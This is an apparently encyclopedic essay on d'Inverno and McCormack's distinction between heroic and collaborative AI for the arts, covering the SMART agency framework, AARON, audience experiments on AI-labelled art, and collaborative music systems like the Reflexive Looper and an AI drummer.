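# Mark d'Inverno and Jon McCormack on heroic versus collaborative AI for the arts

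## The 2015 paper and its two kinds of AI system

Mark d'Inverno and Jon McCormack introduced the terms "heroic AI" and "collaborative AI" in a 2015 conference paper, *Heroic versus Collaborative AI for the Arts*, to describe two ways of designing artificial intelligence for the arts. A heroic system produces art on its own, in the role of a lone creative artist. A collaborative system supports, challenges and provokes the work of a human artist. D'Inverno and McCormack argued that AI researchers should put their effort into collaborative systems.

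D'Inverno is a professor of computer science at Goldsmiths, University of London, and a jazz pianist who leads a quintet. Much of his research concerns software agents, programs that pursue goals for themselves or for someone else. McCormack, of Monash University in Australia, makes and studies generative art, in which the artist designs a process that produces the work. The two had already edited a book together, *Computers and Creativity* (2012).

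D'Inverno and McCormack wrote the paper for "AI and the Arts", a special track at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires in July 2015. D'Inverno was one of the track's three chairs and McCormack sat on its programme committee, so it is unsurprising that the track's call for papers (2015) already contains the contrast, mentioning systems that make art "either autonomously or in collaboration with humans". Its suggested questions include when "work produced solely by machine" might count as art, and which interactions with computers would "inspire, provoke, and challenge us". D'Inverno and McCormack added a preference between the two kinds of system and a theory of agency to support it. IJCAI's *Call for Papers* (2025) for the equivalent track still includes the phrase "autonomously or in collaboration with humans".

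The heroic systems d'Inverno and McCormack had in mind came mostly from computational creativity, the research field that builds and studies software whose behaviour or output people would call creative in a person. The organisers of its annual conference, ICCC (2015), accepted 28 papers outright that year and described the area as "thriving". The field's ambitions included both heroic and collaborative systems. In *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction* (2012), d'Inverno and his regular co-author Michael Luck quoted Simon Colton, a leading figure in the field, who wanted independently creative software that could either work in partnership with people or be an "autonomous artist, musician, writer, designer, engineer or scientist". Colton's own program, the Painting Fool, was an attempt to create an autonomous artist, and he hoped its pictures would one day hang beside human work and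 be valued equally.

Some people in the field were already uneasy about its approach. Colin Johnson had complained in 2012 that it concentrated too much on the individual creator and favoured a romantic view of creativity. In *Attributing Creative Agency*, Oliver Bown objected to the habit of treating the most direct contributor to an artefact as its only author.

### The definitions and the three viewpoints

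D'Inverno and McCormack use the term "heroic AI" for systems designed to produce art autonomously, "without the direct intervention of the artist or programmer". They chose "heroic" to evoke the artist who struggles, often in adversity, to create great works, and they apply it to both the software and the people who build it. Collaborative AI covers systems "designed to augment or support" the practice of human artists, alone or in groups. Later in the paper they call for systems that provoke and challenge as well as support, which would exclude a tool like a spelling checker that only supports a novelist.

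The heroic definition concerns whether anyone intervenes while a system runs, and the collaborative definition concerns what the system is for. A program could therefore satisfy both, even though d'Inverno and McCormack call the concepts opposing. For example, it could run without intervention from start to finish and still exist to provoke the artist who wrote it.

D'Inverno and McCormack then ask their questions from three positions. As artists, they ask how much autonomy anyone would want to hand over, and whether an artist would be happy to set up a system that repeatedly makes art on the artist's behalf with no further involvement. As researchers, they ask where the AI community should spend its effort and whether thinking about art in particular advances the field. As audiences, they ask whether people would stay interested in art made solely by an autonomous system, and whether they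 might also be interested in how an artist works with a machine. Separating the positions helps because the answers can differ. For example, a laboratory could consider a program that paints well unaided a great success even if it is useless to someone who wants to paint.

### The SMART framework

To define machine autonomy, d'Inverno and McCormack drew on *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995). Luck and d'Inverno had complained that researchers used the word "agent" in wildly different ways, and they offered definitions in Z, a notation that uses set theory to specify programs. They later named the scheme SMART, for Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types.

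It starts with attributes, which are features of the world that something could perceive, such as being blue, upright or made of china. The environment is a set of attributes. An entity is a group of attributes that belong together, as those of a tree do. An object is an entity that can act, meaning that it can change the environment. An agent is an object that serves a goal, and a goal is a state of affairs to bring about, so it is also a set of attributes. An autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals.

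Motivations differ in kind from goals. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed, which does not describe a particular state of the world but may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

In the 2012 version every entity carries four sets: its attributes, its capabilities (the actions open to it), its goals and its motivations. All but the first may be empty. The classes then follow from which sets have something in them:

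- Entity: attributes ≠ ∅
- Object: an entity with capabilities ≠ ∅
- Agent: an object with goals ≠ ∅
- Autonomous agent: an agent with motivations ≠ ∅

Each line keeps the conditions above it and adds one more, so each class sits inside the one before:

autonomous agents ⊆ agents ⊆ objects ⊆ entities

If an agent is something that serves a goal, the goal has to come from somewhere, and if it always came from another agent, the chain would never end. The last class, autonomous agents, ends the chain because these agents make their own goals.

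Luck and d'Inverno count even a factory robot as autonomous if it has motivations and can change its goals to serve them. Their example has three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, it may replace the goal of fitting tyres with that of recharging. In later versions, each motivation has a strength that can rise and fall, and the agent has a library of known goals from which it picks those that do most to relieve its motivations.

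The 2015 paper uses a paintbrush as its example. A brush can put paint on paper, so it is an object. While an artist paints with it, it serves the artist's goal and is an agent; "brush has red paint" is one of the goals d'Inverno and McCormack suggest ascribing to it. Anyone who tried to take the brush away at that moment would meet resistance, which they treat as a sign of a social relationship between brush and painter. Once the artist discards the brush, it becomes an object again, though it hasn't physically changed. Agency in this scheme is a relation between a thing and its user, so it can't be identified by examining the thing alone.

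The 1995 paper gives a similar example, a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. For a waiter who thinks it is the customer's, the cup is an agent storing the customer's tea, but for one who doesn't, it is an object to clear away. Luck and d'Inverno add that the cup satisfies a goal but does not possess one.

Autonomy, by contrast, is the ability to generate goals. A brush never has it, while a person or an elephant keeps it even when someone else uses them.

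Something therefore needs very little to count as an "agent". A brush, a piano and a program that suggests alternatives to a composer are all on the same tier while someone uses them, and the program differs mainly in how much it can do in response. Collaborative AI, in these terms, is AI that stays on that tier. D'Inverno and McCormack give the Reflexive Looper, a program that jams with a guitarist, as an example of a system with no musical intentions of its own.

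### AARON and the two meanings of autonomy

Harold Cohen was an established British painter who had exhibited at the Venice Biennale when he moved to California in 1968 and took up computing. From the early 1970s until his death in 2016, he developed AARON, a program that drew pictures and later coloured them as well. At first it drew with machines that Cohen built himself.

AARON easily passes the lower tiers of SMART because it acts by putting marks on paper and serves a goal by producing the kind of picture Cohen wants. It is harder to say whether it has motivations. Nobody intervenes between the start and completion of an image, and d'Inverno and McCormack grant that in this sense AARON is "autonomous in its action". But Cohen kept recoding the program to get new behaviours and aesthetics, and he selected what he considered the best of its large output. The two conclude that it would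 be very hard to think of AARON as having artistic motivations of its own. They add that each edit of the code in effect creates a new kind of agent. This follows the 1995 formalism, where changing an agent's goals or its way of choosing actions makes it a different agent. Luck and d'Inverno also concluded there that a program is an agent, but that autonomy belongs to the programmer who can change its goals.

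Cohen's own account mostly agrees. In a passage reprinted by Right Click Save, a digital art magazine, he wrote of AARON that "it plays the legal moves in the current game" and never develops new ones. Sundararajan (2013), drawing on a long correspondence with Cohen, reports in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* that he searched the output for results he had not anticipated and favoured those that pointed where he wanted to go next. He had always aimed at an autonomous program, yet when AARON came close in 2009, handling colour, form and composition alone, he went through something of a crisis because it could work without him. From 2010 he had it produce underpaintings, which he finished by hand. In the last year of his life, Cohen (2016) called AARON "my collaborator".

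AARON fits the definition of collaborative AI rather well. It also fits the wording of the definition of heroic AI, at least before 2010, because it made whole pictures without intervention. But it fails the SMART test of autonomy, which requires self-generated goals.

D'Inverno had already written about this difference with Luck and Munroe in *Autonomy*, a chapter from the early 2000s that distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, autonomy is independence and comes in degrees. An agent that makes every decision alone has it completely, one that shares decisions has less of it the more parties take part, and one that only follows commands has none. In the second, autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. Luck and colleagues accepted independence as a practical approximation but held that the two differ, because an autonomous agent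 remains autonomous when it needs help from others. The reverse is true of AARON, which is independent while it runs but has no goals of its own.

Later work in computational creativity relies on much the same distinction. According to *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes* (2021), full automation is necessary for creative autonomy but not sufficient, because a fully automated system may still follow its user's goals exactly. An autonomously creative system must also be able to change by itself, whereas AARON changed when Cohen changed it.

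AARON is not heroic by the stricter test. The Painting Fool also seems to fail it, since Colton evaluated its output and improved the program accordingly. Image generators seem to fail it too, because they take their goals from a user's prompt. McCormack and other colleagues later examined art from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021) reports that they judged its capacity for autonomy not significantly higher than that of earlier generative systems.

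Read literally, though, SMART classes some machines as autonomous. The tyre-fitting robot qualifies even though engineers chose its motivations. A painting program with a variable drive for novelty and a library of pictorial goals would also qualify, and by 2012 researchers in computational creativity were developing groups of intrinsically motivated agents roughly like this. To exclude such programs, d'Inverno and McCormack need the further claim that an artistic system "will always embody the goals of the artist". They compare such a system to Damien Hirst's assistants, whose work always embodies Hirst's goals.

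The comparison with Hirst's assistants weakens d'Inverno and McCormack's argument, because the assistants are people whom they themselves call autonomous. If autonomous agents can serve someone else's artistic goals, then serving Cohen's goals cannot be what disqualifies AARON. Sundararajan cites narrower but better evidence that bears directly on whether the program generates goals. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan observed that AARON never chooses to break its rules and never treats its constraints as something it might want to change.

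The stricter test therefore either excludes almost every system or admits programs that d'Inverno and McCormack would hardly call artists. Reading "heroic" as the name of an ambition seems more faithful to their text. They define heroic systems by what people designed them to do, speak of the "intended or implicit role" of the software, and say that the two classes differ in the ambition behind the design. On that reading, a program can change category when its maker's aims change, as AARON arguably did in 2010. However, SMART, which classifies things by their goals and motivations, then does little to separate heroic from collaborative AI.

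### Lone agents and communities of agents

D'Inverno and McCormack also tie their two categories to the history of agent research, in which they see two main streams over the previous thirty years. Researchers in the first tried to build a single agent that would match or exceed human intelligence. The paper's examples are PRS, a reasoning system, Soar, a general cognitive architecture, and Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge. Researchers in the second studied multi-agent systems, in which several agents communicate, negotiate and collaborate. D'Inverno and McCormack describe the two streams as the direct precursors of heroic and collaborative AI respectively.

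The pairing is a reasonable description of what researchers pay attention to. Those in the single-agent tradition studied what a machine can do alone, and those in the multi-agent tradition studied what happens between parties. However, the pairing fits the theory badly, because Cyc and Soar worked largely on problems that people set them and so were hardly autonomous in the SMART sense.

A deeper problem with the collaborative half is that it conflicts with d'Inverno's own earlier work. D'Inverno and Luck had argued in 2012 that multi-agent systems are valuable because their members are autonomous and can refuse to cooperate when it does not suit them. Benevolence, the assumption that an agent will help whenever it can, had "no place" in their account of autonomous agents. Yet the collaborative system of 2015 is benevolent by design, since all the artistic motivations belong to the human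 and the program cannot decline. It is therefore a very capable tool but a poor example of the negotiating agents that multi-agent researchers care about most. In 2012, d'Inverno and Luck had even called autonomy a prerequisite for creativity, and suggested that a musician who treats a program as a motivated agent with its own musical goals is much more likely to form a creative partnership with it.

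The 2015 paper considers a partnership between equals, modelled on Lennon and McCartney, who were clearly both autonomous agents. But d'Inverno and McCormack doubt that artists would respect a machine's artistic sensibilities enough to want that relationship with it. Their view of what artists want is defensible, but it departs from the research tradition they cite in support.

More recent frameworks do not set autonomy against collaboration. *Extended Creativity* (2025) uses autonomy and agency as separate axes to describe how people and AI create together. It defines autonomy as a system's capacity to operate independently and agency as its role and perceived influence among the people around it. *MOSAAIC* (2025) tests six co-creative systems for shared autonomy, which requires that human and machine have comparable ability to make creative choices. Five pass, including LuminAI, an improvising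 dance partner that generates its own movements and adapts them to the human dancer. The exception is Reframer, an image program that cannot depart from the user's prompt. This kind of independence can evidently coexist with collaboration, so if collaborative AI must exclude some form of autonomy, it can only be the kind in which a system generates goals from its own motivations.

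## The case against autonomous artistic systems

D'Inverno and McCormack see "no in-principle reason" to rule out that a machine could one day match or surpass human artists, even if it is in no sense human. They also don't rely on the old objection that a program without a body cannot mean anything by its symbols. A better image or music generator therefore doesn't by itself refute their argument.

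D'Inverno and McCormack differ from the philosopher Anthony O'Hear, who argued in 1995 that machines cannot originate art at all. In their summary, O'Hear holds that art in the full sense grows out of human experience, which artist and audience must share. On his view, a machine can only borrow its meaning from human work, so whatever it makes is pastiche. D'Inverno and McCormack reply that people can at least imagine meaningful communication with earlier hominids or with aliens.

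D'Inverno and McCormack still keep part of O'Hear's argument. Later in the paper they write that art carries traces of the artist's state of mind, and they ask whether an audience could ever empathise with the plight of an AI system. They treat shared experience, which O'Hear considered a condition for making art, as something close to a condition for caring about art.

D'Inverno and McCormack's main objection is that heroic AI ignores the social setting in which people experience art. They ask whether a computer's contribution could "ever be properly valued in a social context". Their question contains both a claim about value, that art with no human choice behind it lacks something important, and a prediction that audiences will lose interest in it. Experiments on audiences can test the prediction but can't settle the claim about value, because audiences might reject good work out of prejudice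 or love work that lacks something important.

### Chess and animal art

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs now beat almost everyone, but d'Inverno and McCormack observe that the public doesn't care to watch two programs play each other and has little interest in watching a person play one. They add that art, unlike chess, has no formal rules or defined outcome and changes with the culture around it.

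The difference in rules matters because the rules of chess let Deep Blue's designers show that they had succeeded, while painting has no rules that would let anyone show the same of a program. Colton, in *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again*, agrees that the arts have only subjective and disputed notions of the best work. However, the objection that art changes applies only to systems with a fixed idea of art. D'Inverno and McCormack criticise heroic systems for having one, and the criticism fits AARON, which never changed its own rules. It would not fit a program that revised its standards in response to new work, and they give no reason to think such a program couldn't be built.

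A match in March 2016, eight months after the paper appeared, provided a counterexample to their remark about spectators. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, and Cade Metz of *Wired*, whom Colton quotes, called one of its moves beautiful. But Metz found a move by Lee just as beautiful, and part of the appeal of such a match is surely its human champion.

D'Inverno and McCormack also argue from the art of other species. Paintings by elephants and primates attract brief curiosity, but nobody builds museums for them, and people value children's art less than adults' art. Computers' art is likely to fare even worse, they argue, because computers "are not even mammals".

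This argument is weak. Its only citation is a 2006 essay from the Elephant Art Gallery, whose name suggests that some people are interested in elephant paintings. An elephant's painting also differs from a Rembrandt in many ways other than the painter's species. The elephant presumably knows nothing of other paintings, whereas an image generator has been trained on vast numbers of them and can produce pictures that pass for human work. Colton objects to the whole scale of comparison because he thinks decades of anthropomorphic talk have led people to see computers as under-developed humans, "perhaps like monkeys or toddlers", when they should see them as non-humans with some intelligence.

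### Choice, process and the lone genius

The argument from choice is stronger. People choose to be artists and go through a process to make each work, and d'Inverno and McCormack argue that this affects how audiences engage with art. A machine programmed to make art cannot make that choice. They add in a footnote that programming it to choose wouldn't solve the problem. They consider the objection that biology has programmed people too, much as it disposes the male bowerbird to build a beautiful nest. They reply that becoming an artist, and understanding what art means socially, takes more than a genetic predisposition.

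That answer points to a difference in complexity, which engineers might one day eliminate. It is also hard to reconcile with SMART, which counts even the tyre-fitting robot as autonomous. If installed motivations are enough for autonomy, d'Inverno and McCormack need to explain why such motivations could never be enough for choosing to make art. But their claim about audiences could still be true without that explanation. People may care whether someone chose to make a picture, and believe that machines never choose, whatever philosophers conclude.

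Colton has a neat demonstration that the author matters. He presents a two-line poem, "Childbirth", by one Maureen Q. Smith, which mentions joy, pain, tears, fears and "my boy". He then reveals that the author was a man, and next that the man was a convicted paedophile, at which point the same words turn sinister. Finally he announces that a program assembled the poem, which leaves the reader with nobody to whom the tears and fears could belong. (In fact, Colton wrote it himself.)

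D'Inverno and McCormack's last argument is that heroic AI revives the idea of the lone creative hero, which they trace to nineteenth-century Romanticism. They find this ironic because "the real hero is the programmer". The software is presented as the struggling artist, but the technical achievement belongs to the people who wrote it.

Others think this picture is also wrong about human artists. Bown (2021), in *Beyond the Creative Species*, calls human artistic activity "primarily social" and thinks most people in the field would agree. The psychologist Danny Oppenheimer, in *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age*, points out that novelists have editors, composers need musicians, and even Michelangelo had to design scaffolding to paint the Sistine Chapel ceiling. If they are right, heroic AI researchers are trying to automate a kind of artist that has rarely existed.

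This criticism also somewhat weakens the argument from choice, which depends on audiences looking behind a work for an artist's decision to make it. A film has hundreds of makers, many of whom work on it because it is their job, and audiences still find it meaningful. Researchers can also hold a mistaken theory of genius and still build a system whose pictures are worth looking at.

### Colton's defence of creative software

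Even Colton, who built the Painting Fool, accepts part of this argument. He imagines a company whose software writes 10,000 symphonies in an hour, all different and each good enough that experts would call it a work of genius if Beethoven had written it. He predicts that the classical music world would find little use for them, that gifted composers would lose no standing, and that people would place "a huge premium" on music that came from human effort. He thinks something similar has already happened in chess, where computers have probably made the game more popular and have made players clearer about the human struggle central to it.

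Colton even defends people who dislike a work because a computer made it. He compares this to disliking a painting because it is pointillist, a preference about process, rather than because the painter is British.

But he reaches a very different conclusion, that if audiences care about the life behind a work, researchers should give software its own experiences to express so that it no longer has to imitate human ones. He sets out seven levels of software. A program at the first level only generates pictures. At the next four levels, in turn, it ranks them by its maker's taste, invents its own aesthetic standards, defends those standards in short essays, and alters its own code. At the sixth, it would record its dealings with people and its surroundings and use these records, along with built-in motivations, to direct its art. At the seventh, it would join the debate about what creativity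 is. Colton concedes that no system comes close to the top two levels. He wants to reach them because he thinks such art would help people understand the machines they live with and, through them, something about being human.

This gives autonomous creative software a purpose that doesn't require anyone to mistake a machine for a person. It is less clear whether the results would hold an audience's interest. The Painting Fool has painted portraits in half a dozen countries, often in front of large crowds, but Colton admits that he is anthropomorphising when he calls those sessions the program's life. A record of them might interest only people who want to know how the program works.

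His prediction about human work has some experimental support. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants, who judged images labelled as human-made to be more creative when they compared them with images labelled as AI-made. But they made these comparisons in a single sitting, and the effect may not translate into a lasting premium in concert halls or salerooms.

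### Experiments with labels

If audiences care about choice and process, they should value a work less when they learn that a machine made it. Researchers test this by showing people the same work under different labels, so that only their beliefs about who made it differ.

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the experiments on visual art. Labelling a work as AI-made moderately reduced how much meaning and creativity people found in it (26 studies). It had small negative effects on feelings such as liking and awe (27 studies) and on the perception of basic features such as colour (six studies). Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan that resistance might fade, as it did with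 photography.

De Rooij also warned that many of these studies present AI as an autonomous artist, although artists mostly use it as a material. The results therefore apply less to ordinary practice, but they are a better test of d'Inverno and McCormack's prediction, which was about autonomous artists.

The penalty extends to writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. In a typical experiment, people read a short text by ChatGPT and were told either that an AI had written it or, falsely, that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Novamag's *The authenticity penalty* reports a Cohen's d of 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a significant penalty in 14 of the 16 experiments. Perceived authenticity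 mediated the effect. Readers found the text less authentic when they thought an AI had written it, and so rated it lower.

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (2026) describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 participants, in which listeners appreciated the same music less and found it less intense when they believed it came from an AI. The effect was stronger among people who considered creativity uniquely human.

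Not every experiment finds a penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 readers one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human byline, an AI byline or none. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human byline, 4.52 with the AI byline and 4.37 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a penalty as large as the one Raj and colleagues found. Its clearest result was about effort. Readers typically guessed that a story with a human byline had taken 148 minutes to write and one with an AI byline six, and those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

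Audiences do seem to look for a process behind the work, as d'Inverno and McCormack said. But the two also doubted whether people would sustain any interest in machine art, and a 6% drop in ratings still leaves a good deal of interest.

The penalty extends to collaborative work. Raj and colleagues also found it for writing that people thought an author had produced with AI help, and *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports it for images that people believed a human and an AI had made together. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* describes two studies in which 774 participants saw identical paintings but were told different things about how they were made. Participants gave artists more credit for using an AI personalised to the artist than for using a standard generator, but they found the paintings no more beautiful and were no readier to call them "true art". If such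 reactions count against heroic AI, they also count to some extent against collaborative AI.

### Blind comparisons and streaming

Outside the laboratory, people often see art without a reliable label identifying whether a person or AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a 2024 test by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 participants judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right. The 26 AI-made pictures received 55.6% of the votes for favourite. Even among the participants who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of that group believed that a person had made it.

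Participants were also 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. They may have preferred pictures they believed were human-made, or assumed that their favourite must be human-made; Chen and colleagues cannot tell which. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a blind listening experiment and leaves the same question open.

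An earlier study, *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Van Hees et al., 2023), also found that people preferred AI images to human-made ones when they didn't know the source, although they could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance.

Artists can be harsher judges. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists to grade ChatGPT's pastiches of their own work. The average score for aesthetic or artistic value was 4.83 out of 10, and the artists felt the pictures lacked a sense of intention. But they knew ChatGPT had made them, so the low score may partly reflect the same bias that the label experiments measure.

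D'Inverno and McCormack expected machines to do well in blind tests. They wrote that fooling an audience would show how far the technology had come but reveal little about the human condition. This reasonably defends their claim about value. They also predicted a loss of interest, but the pictures evidently appeal to people in blind tests, so any such loss must come largely from what people know or believe about the source.

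Streaming figures come closer to measuring sustained interest than a choice of favourite from 50 pictures does. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported in October that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that these account for only 1 to 3% of streams. The low share seems to support the prediction, though it partly reflects Deezer's policy of labelling such tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. Genuine listening may be even lower than the figure suggests, because up to 85% of the streams these tracks received in 2025 were fraudulent.

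Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, found that 69% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, and 60% of streaming users would keep it out of the main charts. Some 74% of streaming users didn't think they had any in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data indicated that 57% did, so many people have evidently saved AI-generated songs without realising it.

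These tracks are also poor examples of heroic AI. "Fully AI-generated" describes how the sound was made. A person still asked for each song and uploaded it, in many cases apparently to earn money from fake plays, so the goals were human.

### A gallery of computer art

D'Inverno and McCormack asked whether anyone could imagine public or private money sustaining a gallery of "autonomous computer art". Art made with AI has certainly attracted money. Bown recalls that paintings made with machine learning sold for large sums at auction in the late 2010s. In the best-known sale, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 in 2018. Oppenheimer described Dataland, a project of the artist Refik Anadol that was then a year from opening, as the world's first AI art museum.

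None of this is autonomous art in d'Inverno and McCormack's sense. Obvious, the Paris collective behind the portrait, chose the paintings that trained the network and picked the image to sell. Anadol calls working with AI "pure collaboration". The Painting Fool comes closer, and it has performed in galleries, science museums and a London pub. But after nearly 20 years of work on it, Colton still only hoped that people would accept it as an artist.

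Buyers and institutions will pay for pictures that a machine generated, at least when there is an artist to talk about. This is consistent with d'Inverno and McCormack's view, since they doubted that people could care about such work as art unless they could see the programmer as an artist. The gallery they asked about would need systems that set their own artistic goals, which nobody has yet, and visitors who kept coming back after the novelty wore off.

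## The case for collaborative systems, and what tests of them show

D'Inverno and McCormack begin their case for collaborative systems with what artists need while they work, including new ideas, feedback, reminders and a clearer sense of their own practice. A collaborative system could suggest alternatives to a half-finished piece, recombine earlier material, or bring back an approach the artist had forgotten. A brush or a piano can't do this because it keeps no record of what the artist has done. D'Inverno and McCormack also expect AI research to benefit, since artists' needs would give researchers clear problems to work on.

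One of their examples is Flow Machines, a research project on whether machines can make people more creative. It was inspired by the computer scientist François Pachet's idea that the future of content is in ourselves and that AI should help people bring it out. The project's technology was later used to make "Daddy's Car", known as "the first structured AI pop song". *Design Considerations for Real-Time Collaboration with Creative Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020) explains that such software represents musical styles as objects that users can explore and change to make styles of their own. Calling "Daddy's Car" an "AI pop song" gives the machine most of the credit, so even a collaborative system can be publicized as heroic AI.

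### How the Reflexive Looper works

D'Inverno and McCormack's main example is the Reflexive Looper, which d'Inverno helped develop. It is a more elaborate version of the loop pedal, a device that records a few bars and repeats them unchanged while the musician plays over them. In *Reflexive Loopers for Solo Musical Improvisation* (2013), Pachet, Roy and colleagues set out to remove the monotony of this repetition. Their looper also plays back only what the musician has played in the same performance, but it chooses the material according to what the musician is doing at that moment.

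The musician first gives the program a tempo and a chord grid, which is the sequence of chords in the tune. The program labels each beat it records with the chord at that point in the grid. When a chord occurs more than once, the program can reuse a recording from one place at another.

The program then works out the musician's role by classifying each bar as bass, chords or melody, using eight features such as average pitch, the time between notes and how often notes sound together. Pachet and colleagues trained the classifier on 315 bars of one jazz standard, "Bluesette". On 3,669 bars from seven other tunes, it made at most 58 mistakes.

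Next the program fills the roles the musician leaves empty. When the guitarist plays a solo, it adds bass and chords, and when the guitarist plays chords, it adds bass and a solo. Pachet and colleagues call this the "other members" principle, after the other members of a jazz trio. If the program has no suitable recording yet, it stays silent.

Several recorded bars may have the right role and the right chord, so the program picks the one that sounds most like the musician's current playing. It measures three things in each bar: average energy, the number of peaks in the signal, and the spectral centroid, which corresponds roughly to brightness. If x holds the three values for the musician's current playing and y those for a recorded bar, the program chooses the bar with the smallest distance:

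d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²]

Soft playing therefore tends to produce a soft accompaniment. Finally, the program joins the chosen pieces of audio, fading each into the next to avoid clicks.

Pachet and colleagues illustrated the system with Pachet's own performance of Miles Davis's "Solar". They reported that musicians enjoyed the looper much more than loop pedals or recorded backing tracks, but gave no figures. They were still planning performances with and without the looper to measure its effect on musicians and audiences. In 2015, d'Inverno and McCormack wrote that the looper sometimes led to "fantastic musical creations" that the musician could not have made alone, but they cited no such comparison.

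Marchini, Pachet and Carré (2017), in *Rethinking Reflexive Looper for structured pop music*, adapted the looper for songs with separate verses and choruses. Most musicians who tried it wanted to pause, disable or force particular parts themselves. They used these controls heavily in test sessions but much less in concerts, where it was usually enough to set rules beforehand about which sections' recordings the program could reuse. This fits d'Inverno and McCormack's belief that artists want to keep making the artistic choices themselves. However, the most regular tester, the pop musician Benoît Carré, also helped design the looper.

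### Lennon, McCartney and the looper

D'Inverno and McCormack attribute the looper's success to its lack of autonomy. They accept that someone could program it with its own sounds and performance ideas, but say it would then collaborate less successfully. They don't mention having tried this.

They also want a partner who stretches the artist. "The Lennon in all of us wants a McCartney for collaboration", they write, and they value collaboration because it leads people where they wouldn't have gone alone.

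The looper is a more limited collaborator than McCartney, who could bring in a song that Lennon would never have written. The looper can only draw on the guitarist's own phrases, and because it looks for the closest match to what the guitarist is playing, it will rarely contrast with the mood. It can still surprise a musician, because an old phrase may suggest something new when it returns over a different part.

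A program can be more provocative than this without having motivations of its own. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes three examples. NOISA monitors how engaged a performer is and adds a subtle melody when engagement drops. Cobbie, a drawing robot, contributes ideas meant to shift the user's thinking, though the user decides when to hand over the pen and where the robot may draw. Lode Encoder, a program for designing game levels, leaves out the usual editing tools so that designers have to combine levels generated by the AI. In SMART terms, each program can have the goal of disturbing someone's habits because a person gave it that goal.

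D'Inverno and McCormack can therefore consistently ask for a system that provokes artists without being autonomous, but they give up a partner whose objections come from its own taste. Lennon had reason to take McCartney's dislike of a verse seriously because McCartney cared how the song turned out. A program that objects because its designer programmed it to may still be useful, but more as a clever exercise than as a second songwriter.

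### More agency for the machine

A year later, in *Designing Improvisational Interfaces*, McCormack and d'Inverno gave the machine a much larger role. They wanted an infrastructure that supports human and machine agency "on an equal footing", and they looked forward to collaborative machines "with their own creative autonomy".

Their description of the looper changed too. In 2015 they said it worked because nobody expected or wanted it to be autonomous "in any way". In 2016 they credited its success to a sense of musical agency, which people often interpreted as autonomy when the machine would "lead". The two accounts are compatible if the looper only seems autonomous to the musician. But then that impression helps make the collaboration work, which the 2015 account leaves out.

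McCormack and d'Inverno observed that artists rarely like to hand over agency, and that someone using a machine with its own agency for the first time is typically "frustrated rather then excited". They declined to say whether such a machine is creative in its own right.

The 2016 paper also helps explain why the looper suits jazz. D'Inverno's quintet could invite the saxophonist Gilad Atzmon to play on an album without a rehearsal because everyone followed a lead sheet, which fixes the tune and the chords. The looper's chord grid serves much the same purpose. Free jazz has no lead sheet, so players must constantly respond to cues. Painters have no equivalent of a chord grid either. McCormack and d'Inverno called extending improvising systems beyond music an open problem.

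By 2020 d'Inverno and McCormack, with four colleagues, were modelling creative AI on a good member of a human team. They took a list of ways teams fail, including lack of trust and fear of conflict, from the management theorist Patrick Lencioni, and imagined an AI with the same faults. It might praise everything a composer wrote, or avoid any suggestion that challenged the composer. They wanted a system that initiates ideas, explains its contributions and can argue for them. They also complained that existing creative systems typically cannot establish intentions, and discussed how a system could develop new goals.

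This revises the 2015 view, because a machine that generates its own goals is autonomous in SMART terms. A partner that argues for its own contributions is hard to describe as having no musical intentions, even if one sees its goals as only steps towards the artist's. McCormack and colleagues still put the artist's practice first and opposed systems designed to replace human creativity, but they no longer assumed that serving the artist requires a machine without goals of its own.

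### The AI drummer

Human improvisers watch each other's faces and movements, but they can normally only hear a program. D'Inverno, McCormack and their colleagues built an AI drummer and tested whether musicians became more absorbed in playing with it when they could see how confident it was (*In a Silent Way*, McCormack, Llano Rodriguez et al., 2019).

They trained a neural network on three hours of improvised duets, in which two drummers each played with two wind players in swing, funk and rock styles. The network learned to predict a bar of drumming from the three bars before it. It assigns a probability to each possible event at each of 48 steps in the bar, and the program samples from these probabilities to decide what to play. The team also used the probabilities to calculate the program's "confidence", which they displayed as a cartoon face. The face smiled and looked straight at the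 musician when confidence was high, and frowned with wandering eyes when it was low.

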